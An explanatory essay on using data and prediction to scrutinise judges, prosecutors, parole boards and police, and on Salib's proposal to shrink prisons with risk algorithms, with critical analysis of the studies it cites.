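The team began by choosing an outcome, as designers of ordinary tools do. They called it "failure to adhere", a play on "failure to appear", meaning that a judge failed to adhere to the US Constitution by setting unaffordable bail without due process of law. In the data, the team counted a judge as having detained someone unlawfully if the person was still in jail on bond after 48 hours. The cutoff comes from local rules, which required a judge to make a first bail decision within 24 hours of the arrest and to review it if the person was still in jail 24 hours later.

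A state had given the researchers access to court records to study trends in judges' bail decisions. By the team's account, the state then paused the study because it considered questions about judges' behaviour too politically risky. The researchers later reused the records to build the tool.

Court files record personal facts about defendants, such as age, marital status and education, but not about judges. The team therefore searched the web for these facts about the judges and added them by hand. They wanted to know whether these traits would predict a judge's behaviour as well as they predict a defendant's.

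After removing invalid entries and outliers, the team used a chi-squared test to find the facts most closely associated with the outcome. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if a fact and the outcome were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose married judges as a group made 500 decisions, unmarried judges made another 500, and 300 of the 1,000 led to long detention. If marriage made no difference, each group should account for about 150 of those. A split of 180 and 120 would give a χ² of 17.1, far above 3.8, which χ² would exceed by chance only about one time in twenty.

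The researchers then tried logistic regression, random forests and a stochastic boosting machine. The boosting machine performed best, with an AUC of 0.79. It builds small decision trees one after another, each using a random part of the data to correct the errors left by the earlier trees. HunchLab, a product that predicts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there, uses the same kind of model. The researchers published their model so that anyone could test it.

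### Problems with the score

The label depends on a reading of the law. Guerrero's (2026) opinion for the California Supreme Court in *In re Kowalczyk* gives that reading a good deal of support. In 2021 Gerald Kowalczyk tried to buy a hamburger with six credit cards, three of which other people had lost. A judge set bail at $75,000. When Kowalczyk asked for release, the court denied him bail entirely, citing 64 earlier convictions and past failures to comply with supervision. He eventually pleaded no contest to one misdemeanor in exchange for the time he had already served.

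The California Supreme Court held in April 2026 that outside capital cases, judges may deny bail only for certain felonies involving violence, sexual assault or threats of great bodily harm. In other cases, any money bail must generally be an amount the defendant can reasonably attain. The state's appeal courts had previously disagreed over whether bail could ever exceed what a person could pay, so a tool that labeled all such bail unconstitutional would have reflected only one side of an unresolved dispute.

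Even under the new ruling, 48 hours in jail is evidence but not proof that a judge broke the law. Guerrero writes that bail need not be easy or convenient to pay, and that a court may reject an unsupported claim of poverty. The tool's rule counts someone who raises the money on the third day as a failure, and might do the same for someone held because of a second case. It also can't distinguish a judge who held a careful hearing from one who read an amount off a list, though due process is largely about that difference. Gouldin's objection to the label "failure to appear" applies here too.

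The comparison with tools that assess defendants is even weaker. The team compared its 79 percent with 65 percent for COMPAS and 66.4 percent for the PSA, and called the result a substantial improvement.

| | Tool for judges | COMPAS | PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure cited | 79% | 65% | 66.4% |
| What it measures | AUC | accuracy | AUC |
| Whose conduct it predicts | a judge's, plus the defendant's ability to pay | a defendant's | a defendant's |
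| When the outcome occurs | within days | up to two years later in the best-known test | while the case is open |

Accuracy and AUC are different quantities, so the COMPAS figure doesn't belong in the comparison. The outcomes also differ in how predictable they are. If judges set bail from a schedule with a fixed amount for each charge, a model given the charge and the defendant's income could predict detention almost perfectly, but its high AUC would be of little use in identifying unfair judges.

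The model also has the usual weaknesses of prediction. A judge who hears mostly violent cases may look worse than a colleague who hears thefts. The chi-squared test treats every decision as independent, though 1,000 decisions might come from ten judges. Two strict judges who each happened to be married could produce most of the difference in the example above. In a small court, age, education and marital status together may identify a single judge, so a flexible model could learn that judge's habits and appear to have learned something about marriage. Anyone using the score to choose new judges would also have to check whether it wrongly flagged women or Black judges more often than others.

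### An argument in the form of a tool

The designers seem to have expected these objections. The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment*, calls it a "speculative project" that "flipped the script" on the usual account of risk tools as criminal justice reform. The project is mainly useful as a counter-argument. A judge who thinks it absurd to infer unconstitutional conduct from her marital status has to explain why a court may infer future crime from a defendant's friends or family.

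The argument is stronger against COMPAS, whose questionnaire covers such things, than against the PSA, which uses age and official records. A supporter of the PSA could also say that a court has to decide today whether to release Doyle and needs some estimate of his risk, while nobody needs to predict how a judge will behave if her past decisions are on file. That reply is a good reason to open the files on judges' decisions rather than actually build the tool.

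### Predicting excessive sentences

A later tool, presented in *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022), has a more practical aim. It uses 57,080 sentences from 2016 and 2017 to predict which federal defendants are likely to receive an unusually long sentence for reasons that should not affect sentencing.

No court labels its own sentences as excessive, so the researchers had to create the label. Their first model estimates the average sentence f(x) for cases with the same legally relevant facts x, such as the offence, criminal record and guideline range, along with the typical spread s(x) around that average. A sentence is "especially lengthy" if it exceeds the level that 90 percent of similar sentences should fall below:

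sentence > f(x) + 1.28 × s(x)

If similar cases average 60 months with a spread of 20, a sentence counts as especially lengthy above about 86 months. If they average 6 months with a spread of 2, the threshold is about 8.6 months. A ten-month sentence can therefore count as especially lengthy when an 80-month sentence for a different kind of case does not. About 6 percent of actual sentences exceeded the threshold for similar cases.

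The second model is a logistic regression that uses only facts that should be irrelevant. These include the defendant's race, age and education, the judge's race and gender, the party of the president who appointed the judge, and the court's location. Its AUC on new cases was 0.64, just inside the range rated "good" in a standard guide to such tools. About 12 percent of the "high risk" group, the fifth of defendants with the highest scores, received an especially lengthy sentence, four times the share in the lowest fifth.

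Meyer and colleagues avoid the selective labels problem because courts record every sentence they impose. Their data still omit some courts and contain almost no information about plea bargaining, which resolves nearly all federal cases.

They suggest that a public defender could consult the score before advising a client on a plea. A prisoner asking a court for a shorter sentence under the First Step Act, a 2018 federal law, could show how far the current one departs from sentences in similar cases. Lawyers could also use the models to list candidates for presidential clemency.

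The tool can find people whom the system treats more harshly than others, but not a system that is too harsh to everyone, a limitation that bears directly on the critique of fairness metrics. If every federal judge doubled every sentence, the average and the spread would double too, and the first model would flag exactly the same people. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their definition takes current practice as more or less reasonable. The ACLU's *What if Algorithms Worked For Accused People, Instead of Against Them?* also acknowledges that the tool's AUC meets existing validation standards, but that this doesn't show that the tool, or any tool that courts already use, makes people's lives better.

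Like Barabas's team, Meyer and colleagues ask readers who reject the tool because of its limits to apply the same objections to tools that score defendants. The argument is harder to reject here because the methods and accuracy are so similar and the consequences of an error are milder. A wrong flag might waste a lawyer's afternoon, whereas Doyle could lose his job over one.

### New York's judges

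Other researchers examine officials without scoring anyone. *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue*, an Inquest article by one of the researchers involved, describes a study of judges' earlier careers that covered nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments. Of the judges studied, 84 had been prosecutors or police officers, and 41 had worked in legal services for poor clients. Because the city rotates judges through its courtrooms, cases reach them more or less at random. The researchers also adjusted for the charge, the defendant's record and other facts.

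Judges with a background in law enforcement were about 4 percentage points more likely to order detention than judges who had worked in neither law enforcement nor legal services. When they set cash bail, the amounts averaged about 32 percent higher. The difference in detention was concentrated in violent felony cases, where New York law gives judges the most discretion. Former legal services lawyers were no more lenient than the comparison group. The researchers suggest that former public defenders may have to appear tough on crime to become judges, while former prosecutors don't have to appear lenient.

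Longer careers in law enforcement were not consistently associated with harsher decisions. This seems better explained by people who already favour severity tending to become prosecutors and then judges than by the job making them severe, though the data do not settle the question.

The researchers estimate that replacing one former law enforcement judge with one from neither background would mean 65 fewer detentions, 17 fewer years in jail and $8.7 million less in jail costs over a ten-year term. The first figure follows from about 166 relevant cases a year and a gap of 3.9 percentage points in detention rates. The other two are less certain because the researchers assumed an average stay of 97 days for everyone they counted as detained, including people who paid their bail at once. People whom only the stricter judge would detain may well leave sooner.

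To estimate racial disparity in New York bail decisions, Arnold and colleagues had to separate discrimination from differences in average risk despite the selective labels problem. Their method requires only two missing numbers, the average risk in each group.

Suppose a judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and 20 of the white defendants and 30 of the Black defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released.

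| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released, out of 100 | 84 | 71 |
| Released and then had misconduct | 12 | 15 |
| Released without misconduct | 72 | 56 |
| Share released among those who would have misconduct | 12/20 = 60% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Share released among those who would not | 72/80 = 90% | 56/70 = 80% |

The raw gap in release rates is 13 points. The gap is 10 points between people who would behave the same way, and the other 3 come from the difference in risk. Court records supply everything in the top three rows. Only the totals of 20 and 30 are missing, and Arnold and colleagues estimate them from lenient judges. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among released people would equal the average for the whole group. No judge is that lenient, so the researchers plot the misconduct rates for judges who release most people and extend the line to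 a release rate of 100 percent.

In the real data, the average gap was 6.8 points, of which the study attributes 4.2 to discrimination, intended or not. Accounting for the charge, criminal record and other recorded facts reduced the 4.2 points by only 0.7. By the study's most conservative estimate, 87 percent of judges discriminated against Black defendants, and stricter judges discriminated more.

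They also simulated a remedy, in which officials set race-specific release quotas for judges. Quotas for the most discriminatory judges alone reduced average discrimination by 36 percent, and quotas for all judges nearly eliminated it. American courts would probably be hostile to explicit racial quotas. A quota could also close the gap by making judges release fewer white defendants, which would leave more people in jail.

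The data predate New York's 2020 bail reform, but a raw gap remained in 2024. That year, judges set bail or ordered detention in violent felony cases at rates 11 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic people than for white people, according to Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026). We can't tell from that figure alone whether the gap reflects discrimination or differences between the cases.

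Averages across a court can also hide disagreements between judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted models to each judge's decisions and then applied them to other judges' cases. Models that described one judge well made far more errors on two colleagues' decisions, and most judges were inconsistent with one another. The study then searched for simple rules describing the cases on which particular pairs of judges disagree. A court could use these rules to give judges feedback without publishing a ranking.

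### Prosecutors, parole boards and police

Researchers know less about prosecutors, partly because much of their work happens in private. Meyer and colleagues cite one useful clue, a study of drug cases after new sentencing rules set weight thresholds for harsher treatment. The share of cases with recorded weights just above the threshold rose substantially, especially for Black and Hispanic defendants. This pattern is hard to explain by a change in what people carried, and researchers who treated the recorded weight as a fact about the defendant could not have detected it.

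Few California district attorneys' offices tracked what happened at bail hearings, according to UCLA Law's *Coming Up Short* (2022). An office that doesn't record what bail its lawyers request can't check whether they request higher bail for some groups than for others.

California's parole board leaves a richer record because it transcribes its hearings. In 2021 the legal scholar Kristen Bell and computer scientists at Stanford proposed the Recon Approach, which uses software to extract facts from tens of thousands of these transcripts, such as a prisoner's disciplinary record and programme history. Researchers can then look for patterns in the board's decisions, such as whether similar prisoners fare differently depending on the commissioner or on whether they paid for a lawyer. They can also find refusals that look inconsistent with the board's other decisions and ask a person to review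 them. The software predicts what the board would usually do, so an unusual refusal isn't necessarily a mistake. If the board were consistently too strict, few of its refusals would look unusual.

Meyer and colleagues describe work by Helsby and others that used data to predict which police officers would have an adverse interaction with a member of the public. Departments can use such early intervention systems to offer an officer training or counselling before someone gets hurt. But the predictions depend on which incidents are recorded. A department that discourages complaints or clears its own officers will record fewer incidents, so its worst officers may look safe. Officers sent to violent areas may also look dangerous because of their assignments. Critics raise similar objections to using arrests to measure crime, and those objections deserve the same weight here.

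Outside records can partly make up for this. In August 2025 universities and news organisations in California opened a searchable database of police misconduct and use-of-force files, with about 1.5 million pages on nearly 12,000 cases. They used AI to help sort the documents, which were too many for any newsroom to read in full. Reporters, defence lawyers and grieving families can use the database to find out what a police department already has on file, though it doesn't score officers.

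Using AI to scrutinize police depends on departments handing over their records. Murtaugh Barish (2026), in *Inglewood won't be required to post police records online after all*, reports that a court found the city of Inglewood had systematically dodged the state law requiring the release of these records, but did not make the city put them online.

### Volunteers in the courtroom

Where courts don't publish data, people can attend hearings and record what happens. La Defensa, a Los Angeles group that campaigns for changes to the legal system, trains volunteers to do this. *Some court-watchers say LA judges are setting higher bail for Latinos* (Hernández, 2026) describes the group's latest report, which covers 140 cases that volunteers watched between January and November 2025. Average bail for defendants they took to be Latino was $157,700, more than 15 times the average for white defendants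 and nearly three times the average for Black defendants. When setting bail, judges considered defendants' ability to pay in only a quarter of cases.

The court replied that the findings did not appear to account for defendants' charges or criminal records, and that 140 cases out of about 272,000 were too few for firm conclusions. La Defensa says comparable charges still led to unequal bail, but its report did not list the charges, so outsiders can't check that claim.

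The court's first objection is strong. The second is only partly right, because the number of cases observed and how volunteers chose them matter more than the share of the total. A random sample of 140 can estimate a proportion such as one quarter to within about 7 percentage points. An average bail amount is far less stable. If 50 of the defendants were Latino, a single bail of $5 million would add $100,000 to their average. The finding about ability to pay is therefore more useful than the ratio of 15 to one, though it too depends on what volunteers could hear. The group also sent volunteers to busy courtrooms that handle arraignments and pretrial hearings, so its sample may not represent the whole county.

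Law students had similar concerns after watching hearings in two of the city's courthouses in October 2023. Davis Vanguard's *Los Angeles Judges Still Keeping People in Jail Pretrial* (2024) reports that they concluded judges were still detaining people on bail they couldn't afford. Volunteers also watch courts in Illinois, and Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice's *Changing Landscapes* (2026) collects observations from the second year of the state's Pretrial Fairness Act.

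### Who controls the data

La Defensa knew that its sample was small. In November 2025 it asked the court for ten years of records with names removed, to compare bail across judges, courthouses and groups. By July 2026 it had not received them, Hernández reports. The court criticised the volunteers for having too little data while holding the data they had asked for. Only the court can provide better evidence, though a court may have sound reasons to take time over such a request, including privacy and the cost of preparing the files.

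Inquest notes that the study of New York judges' careers was possible only because the state's bail reform law requires courts to publish detailed arraignment records that include judges' names. Most places publish nothing comparable. Defendants cannot withhold their own files in this way, since a pretrial officer can score Doyle without asking him. Any programme for studying officials therefore needs disclosure laws before better models, because without such laws researchers will mostly learn about the places most willing to release records.

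### Judicial independence

Judges are supposed to decide each case on the law and the evidence, without worrying about how the decision will affect their rating. France acted on this concern in 2019, when it banned people from using judges' names to analyse, compare or predict their decisions, with penalties of up to five years in prison.

A public score could do harm. If a newspaper ranked judges by detention rate, a judge with 50 cases and a true rate of 50 percent could easily appear anywhere between 36 and 64 percent by chance. Measuring one judge's rate to within 4 points, the size of the career effect in New York, would take about 600 cases, or three to four years of work for a typical judge in that study. Cases would also have to be assigned to judges at random, or the ranking might only reflect which judges worked the difficult shifts.

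Campaigners on both sides can also use the same records. One group could publish a list of judges who jail too many people, and another could list judges whose released defendants were arrested again. Inquest argues that judges already feel much more pressure over releases than over detentions, because a crime by someone they released can make headlines and an unnecessary detention almost never does. Figures on detention could correct that imbalance, but they might also lead judges to decide cases with their statistics in mind.

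Judicial independence protects a judge's freedom to decide a case, but it doesn't require hiding patterns across thousands of cases from the public. Appeal courts already review and reverse individual decisions. The independence objection is strongest against predictive scores for named judges, especially scores based on the judges' personal traits. It is weak against Arnold and colleagues' citywide average, or private feedback that shows two judges where they disagree.

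### Findings that nobody has to act on

A high score can help put Doyle in jail the same afternoon, while a study showing that his judge discriminates may have no effect on anyone. Even the law that seems to fit best is hard to use. Arnold and colleagues explain that federal rules against practices with an unjustified racial impact generally cover state courts that receive federal money, but that since a 2001 Supreme Court decision only the federal government can enforce them, so a defendant can't sue.

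Court rulings don't automatically change what judges do either. In 2021 the California Supreme Court held in *Humphrey* that judges may not detain people solely because they are poor. A year later UCLA Law found no evidence that median bail amounts had fallen statewide. After the 2026 ruling in Kowalczyk's case, Chesa Boudin, the former San Francisco district attorney who had helped bring *Humphrey*, warned in a Miami Herald opinion piece that such victories are easily ignored.

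Evidence about judges can support a formal complaint or change whom a mayor appoints. In its *San Mateo County Superior Court Complaint* (2024), Civil Rights Corps used court watchers' notes to ask the court where Kowalczyk's case began to investigate and retrain its judges. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has told the committee that screens judicial candidates to recruit public defenders and legal services lawyers. However, Inquest reports that his first three appointments were former prosecutors from a pool his predecessor's committee had vetted.

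California's Racial Justice Act goes further by letting defendants challenge a charge, conviction or sentence with evidence of racial bias, including statistics about how the county has treated similar people. The US Supreme Court rejected this kind of statistical argument when Warren McCleskey made it. *Families react after judge delays Nicole Linton's sentencing* (Peters, 2026) covers a Los Angeles case in which the defence filed a motion under the act a week before the judge delayed sentencing. The victims' relatives had to wait longer, but a judge has to rule on the motion, so data about officials can affect the outcome of a case under this law.

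The strongest arrangement is a binding settlement with someone to check compliance. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has one for misdemeanor bail. It forbids the sheriff to enforce cash bail unless the judge's record meets the settlement's requirements, and an independent monitor publishes regular reports. In its ninth report, the ODonnell Monitor (2026) writes that judges have been unwilling to move forward with proposals to provide lawyers at the first hearing. Virtually everyone arrested for a misdemeanor in the county still faces the judge without a lawyer.

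## The case for using prediction to shrink prisons

One proposal is to keep scoring defendants and prisoners but use the scores to release as many of them as possible. In *Abolition by Algorithm* (Michigan Law Review), Salib (2025) accepts most of what abolitionists say about the harm that prisons and police do, and concludes that the state should rely on algorithms far more than it does now.

### Salib's argument

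The first premise is that reform can't remove most of the harm prisons do. Even a clean, well-run prison separates people from their families, and few employers hold a job open for someone in prison.

The second is that indiscriminate cuts raise crime. Salib cites a 2019 study of federal police grants, in which hiring ten officers prevented about one murder, five rapes and twenty robberies a year. After a court forced California to reduce its prison population, property crime rose, although the estimated effect on violent crime depended on the statistical method. Salib thinks voters reasonably feared such effects. In June 2020, 41 percent of Democrats supported cutting police budgets, but by late 2021 only 25 percent did. Legalising minor offences wouldn't empty the prisons, since drug possession is the most serious offence of fewer than 4 percent of state prisoners.

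The third premise is that good predictions let officials cut prison populations selectively. Officials would release people in order of risk, starting with the lowest, and stop where crime would begin to rise. The better the algorithm separates risky people from safe ones, the more people officials can release.

Salib believes existing tools have freed few people because legislators set targets too low, agencies use outdated models and judges can ignore the scores. He wants the scores to constrain judges more. Judges who depart from a score might have to explain why in writing, or give their own probability estimate that others can later check. The strictest version would allow no departures, though he would wait for public support before trying it.

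His estimates of what this could achieve are large:

| Practice | Higher estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jail before trial | 41.9% fewer people | 18.5% fewer |
| Parole in New York | 80% of applicants released, up from 20% | about 50% released |
| Police street stops | 88% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Police patrols | 83% to 92% fewer | 50% fewer |

The first row comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulation. Its cautious figure is based on the assumption that everyone the judges jailed would have offended if released, which is surely too pessimistic. The patrol figures are much weaker. The higher one is based on the assumption that police now patrol 60 percent of a city and could prevent as much crime by patrolling only the 5 or 10 percent that an algorithm picks.

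Salib also suggests applying the parole result at sentencing, so that up to 80 percent of convicted people would never go to prison. He admits that no direct evidence supports this. People who come up for parole have usually served years already, and only 40 percent of New York's state prisoners have sentences that allow parole.

### The New York parole study

The parole figures come from Laqueur and Copus's *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2022). They trained a model on 4,168 men whom New York's parole board released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 facts about each man, such as his age, sentence and arrest history. Their method, Super Learner, fits several kinds of model, tests each on people left out of its training data, and combines them using weights based on how well each predicted. The AUC was 0.79 for any arrest within three years and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest.

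They then scored the men whom the board had turned down. Their predicted risks were very similar to those of the released men, so the board was keeping many low-risk men in prison and releasing many high-risk ones. The board may have been punishing men for their original crimes rather than judging their risk of committing another. Only about 1 percent of the released men who had committed second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent crime, compared with almost 12 percent of those who had committed third-degree burglary.

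The selective labels problem arises here too, so Laqueur and Copus looked for people who could stand in for the missing cases. One group was 6,784 men who never got parole and left prison when their sentences ended. The model predicted that 9 percent would be arrested for a violent felony, and 11.7 percent were. They also tested the model on men released in 2017, when the board became more lenient after press criticism and the arrival of new commissioners. The model predicted that 15 percent of these men would be arrested again within a year, and 17.6 percent were.

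These errors are modest, but both make release look safer than it is. The researchers therefore repeated their calculation assuming that the men denied parole were twice as risky as predicted. The possible release rate fell from 80 to 49 percent, still more than double the actual rate. The board could also have released each racial group at the same rate with almost no loss.

### What "no increase in crime" means

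Salib writes that the algorithm could release 80 percent of parole applicants with no increase in crime. The study supports a narrower claim. It held constant the *share* of released people who have a new arrest, but the number of released people quadruples. The difference is easier to see for 1,000 applicants:

| Who leaves prison | New arrest within three years | New violent felony arrest |
|---|---|---|
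| 200 people chosen by the board | 66 | 12 |
| The 200 with the lowest predicted violence risk | 20 | 4 |
| The 800 with the lowest predicted risk | up to 264 | up to 48 |
| All 1,000 | 350 | 80 |

The numbers follow from the study's percentages, assuming its predictions are accurate. A board that wanted no more than 66 people with new arrests would have to release far fewer than 800.

The table also makes release look worse than it is, because it counts no arrests for people who stay in prison. Most of them will eventually be released, and some will then be arrested again. Among the men who served their full sentences, the typical wait between the last hearing and release was nine months, so parole would have made many of their later arrests happen sooner instead of adding new ones. But Salib's sentencing proposal would release people years earlier, and the extra time outside prison could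 add substantially to arrests.

The last row also makes it unclear how much of the gain depends on the algorithm. Releasing everyone would have raised the share with a new arrest to a predicted 35 percent, only four points above the 2012–2015 average of 31 percent. Laqueur and Copus ask whether New York needs a parole board at all. The board itself raised its release rate to 43 percent by 2018, after the change of commissioners. The researchers say they do not advocate using their algorithm to decide parole, and these results suggest why a state might not need it.

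*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2017) offers evidence from practice rather than simulation. It used a design close to a randomised experiment to evaluate forecasts that Pennsylvania's parole board used. Laqueur and Copus cite it as showing that machine learning can improve release decisions. But Pennsylvania's main aim was to identify people likely to commit violent crimes, and the board still made the final decisions. No state has tried the rule Salib proposes, so nobody has observed its effect on crime.

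### Street stops

On police stops, Salib cites a 2016 study by Sharad Goel and two colleagues. It examined New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which officers stopped people they suspected of carrying weapons. In 43 percent of the stops, the chance of finding a weapon was below 1 percent. An algorithm could pick out 6 percent of the stops, and those alone would have yielded at least half the weapons.

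To find the other half, Salib supposes that police could stop an equal number of similarly suspicious people whom they had previously missed. Total stops would then be 12 percent of the original number, a cut of 88 percent. If weapons were twice as hard to find among those people, the additional stops would be 12 percent of the original number instead of 6, and the cut would be 82 percent.

But the algorithm relies on facts that officers record when they stop someone, such as a suspicious object, and no such records exist for people they didn't stop. The lower estimate stays closer to the evidence. Police would have found 90 percent of the weapons by making only the 58 percent of their stops most likely to turn one up, so they could have cut stops by 42 percent if they had accepted missing the other 10 percent of weapons. Salib expects better targeting to make up that loss.

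### Bias-impact

A policy that frees most prisoners could still leave the prison population more racially skewed. Salib gives the example of a country with one million prisoners, where Black people are 12 percent of the population and 33 percent of the prisoners. A new policy cuts the number of prisoners to 100,000, of whom 40 percent are Black.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in prison | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
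| Black prisoners | 330,000 | 40,000 |
| Black prisoners if their share matched the population | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| **Excess** | **210,000** | **28,000** |

A test that compares shares would mark the policy down, because the Black share of prisoners has grown. Salib thinks this misses what matters most about discrimination, which is the number of people it hurts. He proposes a measure called bias-impact, the percentage fall in the number of people who suffer a harmful outcome because of their race:

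B = [(A₁ − F₁) − (A₂ − F₂)] / (A₁ − F₁)

A is the number of people in the disadvantaged group who suffer the outcome, and F is the number who would if the policy were fair. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Here B is (210,000 − 28,000)/210,000, or 87 percent.

The value of F depends on what counts as fair. In the example, fairness means that a group's share of prisoners matches its share of the population, so any excess counts as discrimination, even if some of it reflects differences in offending. For street stops, Salib uses predictive parity instead. Police found contraband in 3.8 percent of stops of white people and 2.5 percent of comparable stops of Black people. If stops of Black people had found contraband as often as stops of white people, police would have needed only 66 stops for every 100 they made to find the same amount, so he attributes the other 34 to bias.

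With population shares as the standard, the formula reduces to

B = 1 − s × k

where s is the fraction of prisoners who remain and k is the factor by which the Black excess share has grown. In the example, s is 0.1. The excess share rises from 21 to 28 percentage points, so k is 1.33. If the policy had freed 90 percent of every group, k would be 1 and B would be 90 percent. The more skewed distribution therefore costs only about 3 points.

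This shows how much the measure improves with cuts of any kind. If the policy left 200,000 people in prison and every one of them was Black, the excess would be 176,000, and bias-impact would still show a 16 percent improvement. The measure can also improve when the prison population doesn't shrink. A government could replace 210,000 Black prisoners with 210,000 people from other groups, and B would be 100 percent with a million people still in prison. Bias-impact is useful for showing that a smaller prison system can wrong fewer people while looking less fair, but it should be reported with the total number of prisoners and their racial shares.

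Salib grants that a group's share of the prison population can matter in itself, since a skewed population suggests that society values some groups more than others. He also thinks that stereotypes weaken when an outcome becomes rare. He notes that lightning is more likely to strike tall people, but nobody avoids walking beside them. This argument is weaker for prison, because people would still see prisoners in news reports and films even if there were few of them.

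### The Super Difference Principle

Salib adapts the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle to decide when a less equal distribution is acceptable. Rawls's principle allows an inequality only if it leaves the worst-off people better off than any alternative would. Salib's "Super Difference Principle" also requires that the group that started worst off gain the most.

His example passes if we measure gains in percentage points. With a total population of 300 million, the share of Black citizens in prison falls from 0.92 to 0.11 percent, a gain of 0.81 points. The share of white citizens in prison falls from 0.17 to 0.02 percent, a gain of 0.15 points. If we measure gains proportionally, white citizens gain slightly more, because white imprisonment falls by 90 percent and Black imprisonment by 88 percent. Percentage points seem the better guide here, since they measure the share of each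 group's citizens who get out of prison.

The first part of the test is harder to pass than Salib acknowledges. He treats Black citizens as the worst-off group and looks at their average risk of prison. But the worst-off people under the new policy are the 100,000 who remain in prison, and an average that includes their free neighbours doesn't measure how well they live. Releasing half of them as well, or improving their conditions, might help the worst-off people more.

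Salib also argues that fewer arrests would slow the growth of inequality over time. An arrest can cost someone a job, which can lead to another arrest, and he compares this to the spread of a virus. The total grows if each arrest causes more than one further arrest on average, and shrinks if it causes fewer. In his example, Black workers average one arrest per job and white workers half an arrest, and people lose their jobs only after two, so neither group enters a spiral. The example leaves out people with more arrests than average. If arrests fell at random, about 26 percent of the Black workers and 9 percent of the white workers would have at least two. The model is a plausible reason to reduce arrests, but Salib offers no estimate of the real rates.

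### Deterrence and punishment

A rule based only on risk would give no weight to the seriousness of the crime. Based on the New York figures, it would release many people convicted of murder before people convicted of burglary. Someone who thinks punishment should fit the crime would object even if none of the people released reoffended.

The rule could also weaken the threat of prison for everyone else. A person who expected a low score could commit a first crime expecting to stay free. Salib replies that such people may be unable to guess their scores, and that designers could retrain the algorithm if more of them offended. Police could also offset the weaker threat by solving more crimes, since criminologists find that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence.

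The last reply is the best of the three, though it would mean giving up some of the promised cuts in policing. The first reply conflicts with the demand that defendants be able to understand and challenge their scores. The PSA's formula is public, so anyone could work out in advance how much a new charge would count against them.

### Would legislatures adopt it?

Louisiana has already made a risk score binding, but to deny parole rather than to grant release. Its TIGER tool grew out of a 2014 federal effort to help states reduce their prison populations. According to Louisiana State University, whose researchers helped build the tool, a low score contributed to the release of Theortric Givens after 44 years in Angola prison. The 2024 law then made the score an automatic bar to parole, which seven national experts told ProPublica and Verite News no other state does.

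Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when the state cancelled his hearing because the tool rated him a moderate risk. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. ProPublica later reported that the corrections analyst James Austin expects the state's recent policies, which include ending parole for nearly all new crimes, to almost double its prison population within six years.

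Salib responds to people who fear that the same will happen elsewhere by arguing that better predictions can reduce both imprisonment and crime, so each side could get something it wants. In the New York study, the board could have released the same number of people and cut the share rearrested from 33 percent to as little as 10 percent. A compromise might release more people than the board did and still result in fewer new arrests. Salib expects large, Democratic-leaning cities to prefer the option that imprisons fewer people.

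The bargain is possible, but state legislatures, not cities, write most parole and sentencing laws. More than two dozen states have paroled fewer people over the past five years.

One of Salib's legal suggestions adds to the risk. The US Supreme Court has restricted mandatory sentence increases based on facts that a jury didn't decide. To get around this, he proposes that legislators set high default sentences and require reductions for low-risk people. A later legislature could repeal the reductions and keep the high sentences.

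### The people who stay inside

Salib's policy would use predictions to decide whom to detain as well as whom to release. Like the policy in the New York bail simulation, it would jail some people whom judges now release. Sam Doyle, whose new-arrest score is 5 out of 6, could be one of them. He might have a better chance of release with a lenient judge than under a binding rule.

Alonzo Allen had the same moderate rating as Alexander when he went before Louisiana's parole board in 2021. The warden praised his work on his addictions and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. The board released him, and nearly four years later he was sober and driving a truck. Many people with a moderate rating stay out of trouble, so his success doesn't prove the score wrong. But the hearing gave him a chance to persuade the board, which he would not have had under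 a binding rule based on a score he couldn't improve.

A state could reduce this problem by updating scores as people change and by capping every sentence, whatever the risk. Salib's rule has no cap, so someone whose predicted risk stayed high could be imprisoned indefinitely.

### Would abolitionists accept the name?

Salib concedes that his plan is not total abolition. He calls it a "non-reformist reform", the legal scholar Amna Akbar's term for a partial change that shifts power away from police and prisons. He adds that it could exceed the activist Mariame Kaba's interim goal of halving the police.

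Salib's plan fits its name better in how far it would shrink prisons than in how it would do so. Prosecutors, police and prison officials would keep their powers, and the state would have a stronger reason to confine the people it still held. An essay in Inquest warns that "optimizing injustice will simply produce optimized injustice". It argues for changing the laws that let the state imprison people for what they might do, whereas Salib's plan would make that the main reason for imprisonment.

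He replies that the alternatives abolitionists favour can't yet replace much policing or prison. Eugene, Oregon, has long sent mental health workers to some emergency calls, but they handle only 17 percent of all calls and almost none that involve a reported crime. A randomised trial of a restorative programme for domestic violence found no significant effect on reoffending. This evidence is a fair reason to doubt that states could close prisons quickly, but it gives less support for making algorithms the centre of an abolitionist programme, especially since the New York board more than doubled its release rate by other means.

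### Asking abolitionists what they want from AI

For *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine American practitioners of restorative and transformative justice. Restorative justice tries to repair the harm a person has caused, and transformative justice also addresses the conditions that led to it. Both often bring the people involved together in a facilitated circle. Six of the practitioners then joined the researchers for a "dreaming session", where small groups imagined how technology could help them mediate a conflict.

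They wanted help with agendas, emails and teaching materials, and someone to debrief with after a hard session. They also wanted records of their results, because funders ask how many people they have helped and whether reoffending has fallen. None of the tasks they chose involves predicting who will commit a crime.

Wang and colleagues drew six principles from the interviews, such as "violence creates more violence", and turned them into questions about a language model's answers. One question is whether the answer avoids words like "punishment", and another is whether it helps the practitioner look for alternatives when the courts would make the harm worse. The team planned to give several models the same tasks, run each prompt ten times, and have annotators compare the answers. They preferred the simplest model that could do the job, since these groups have little money.

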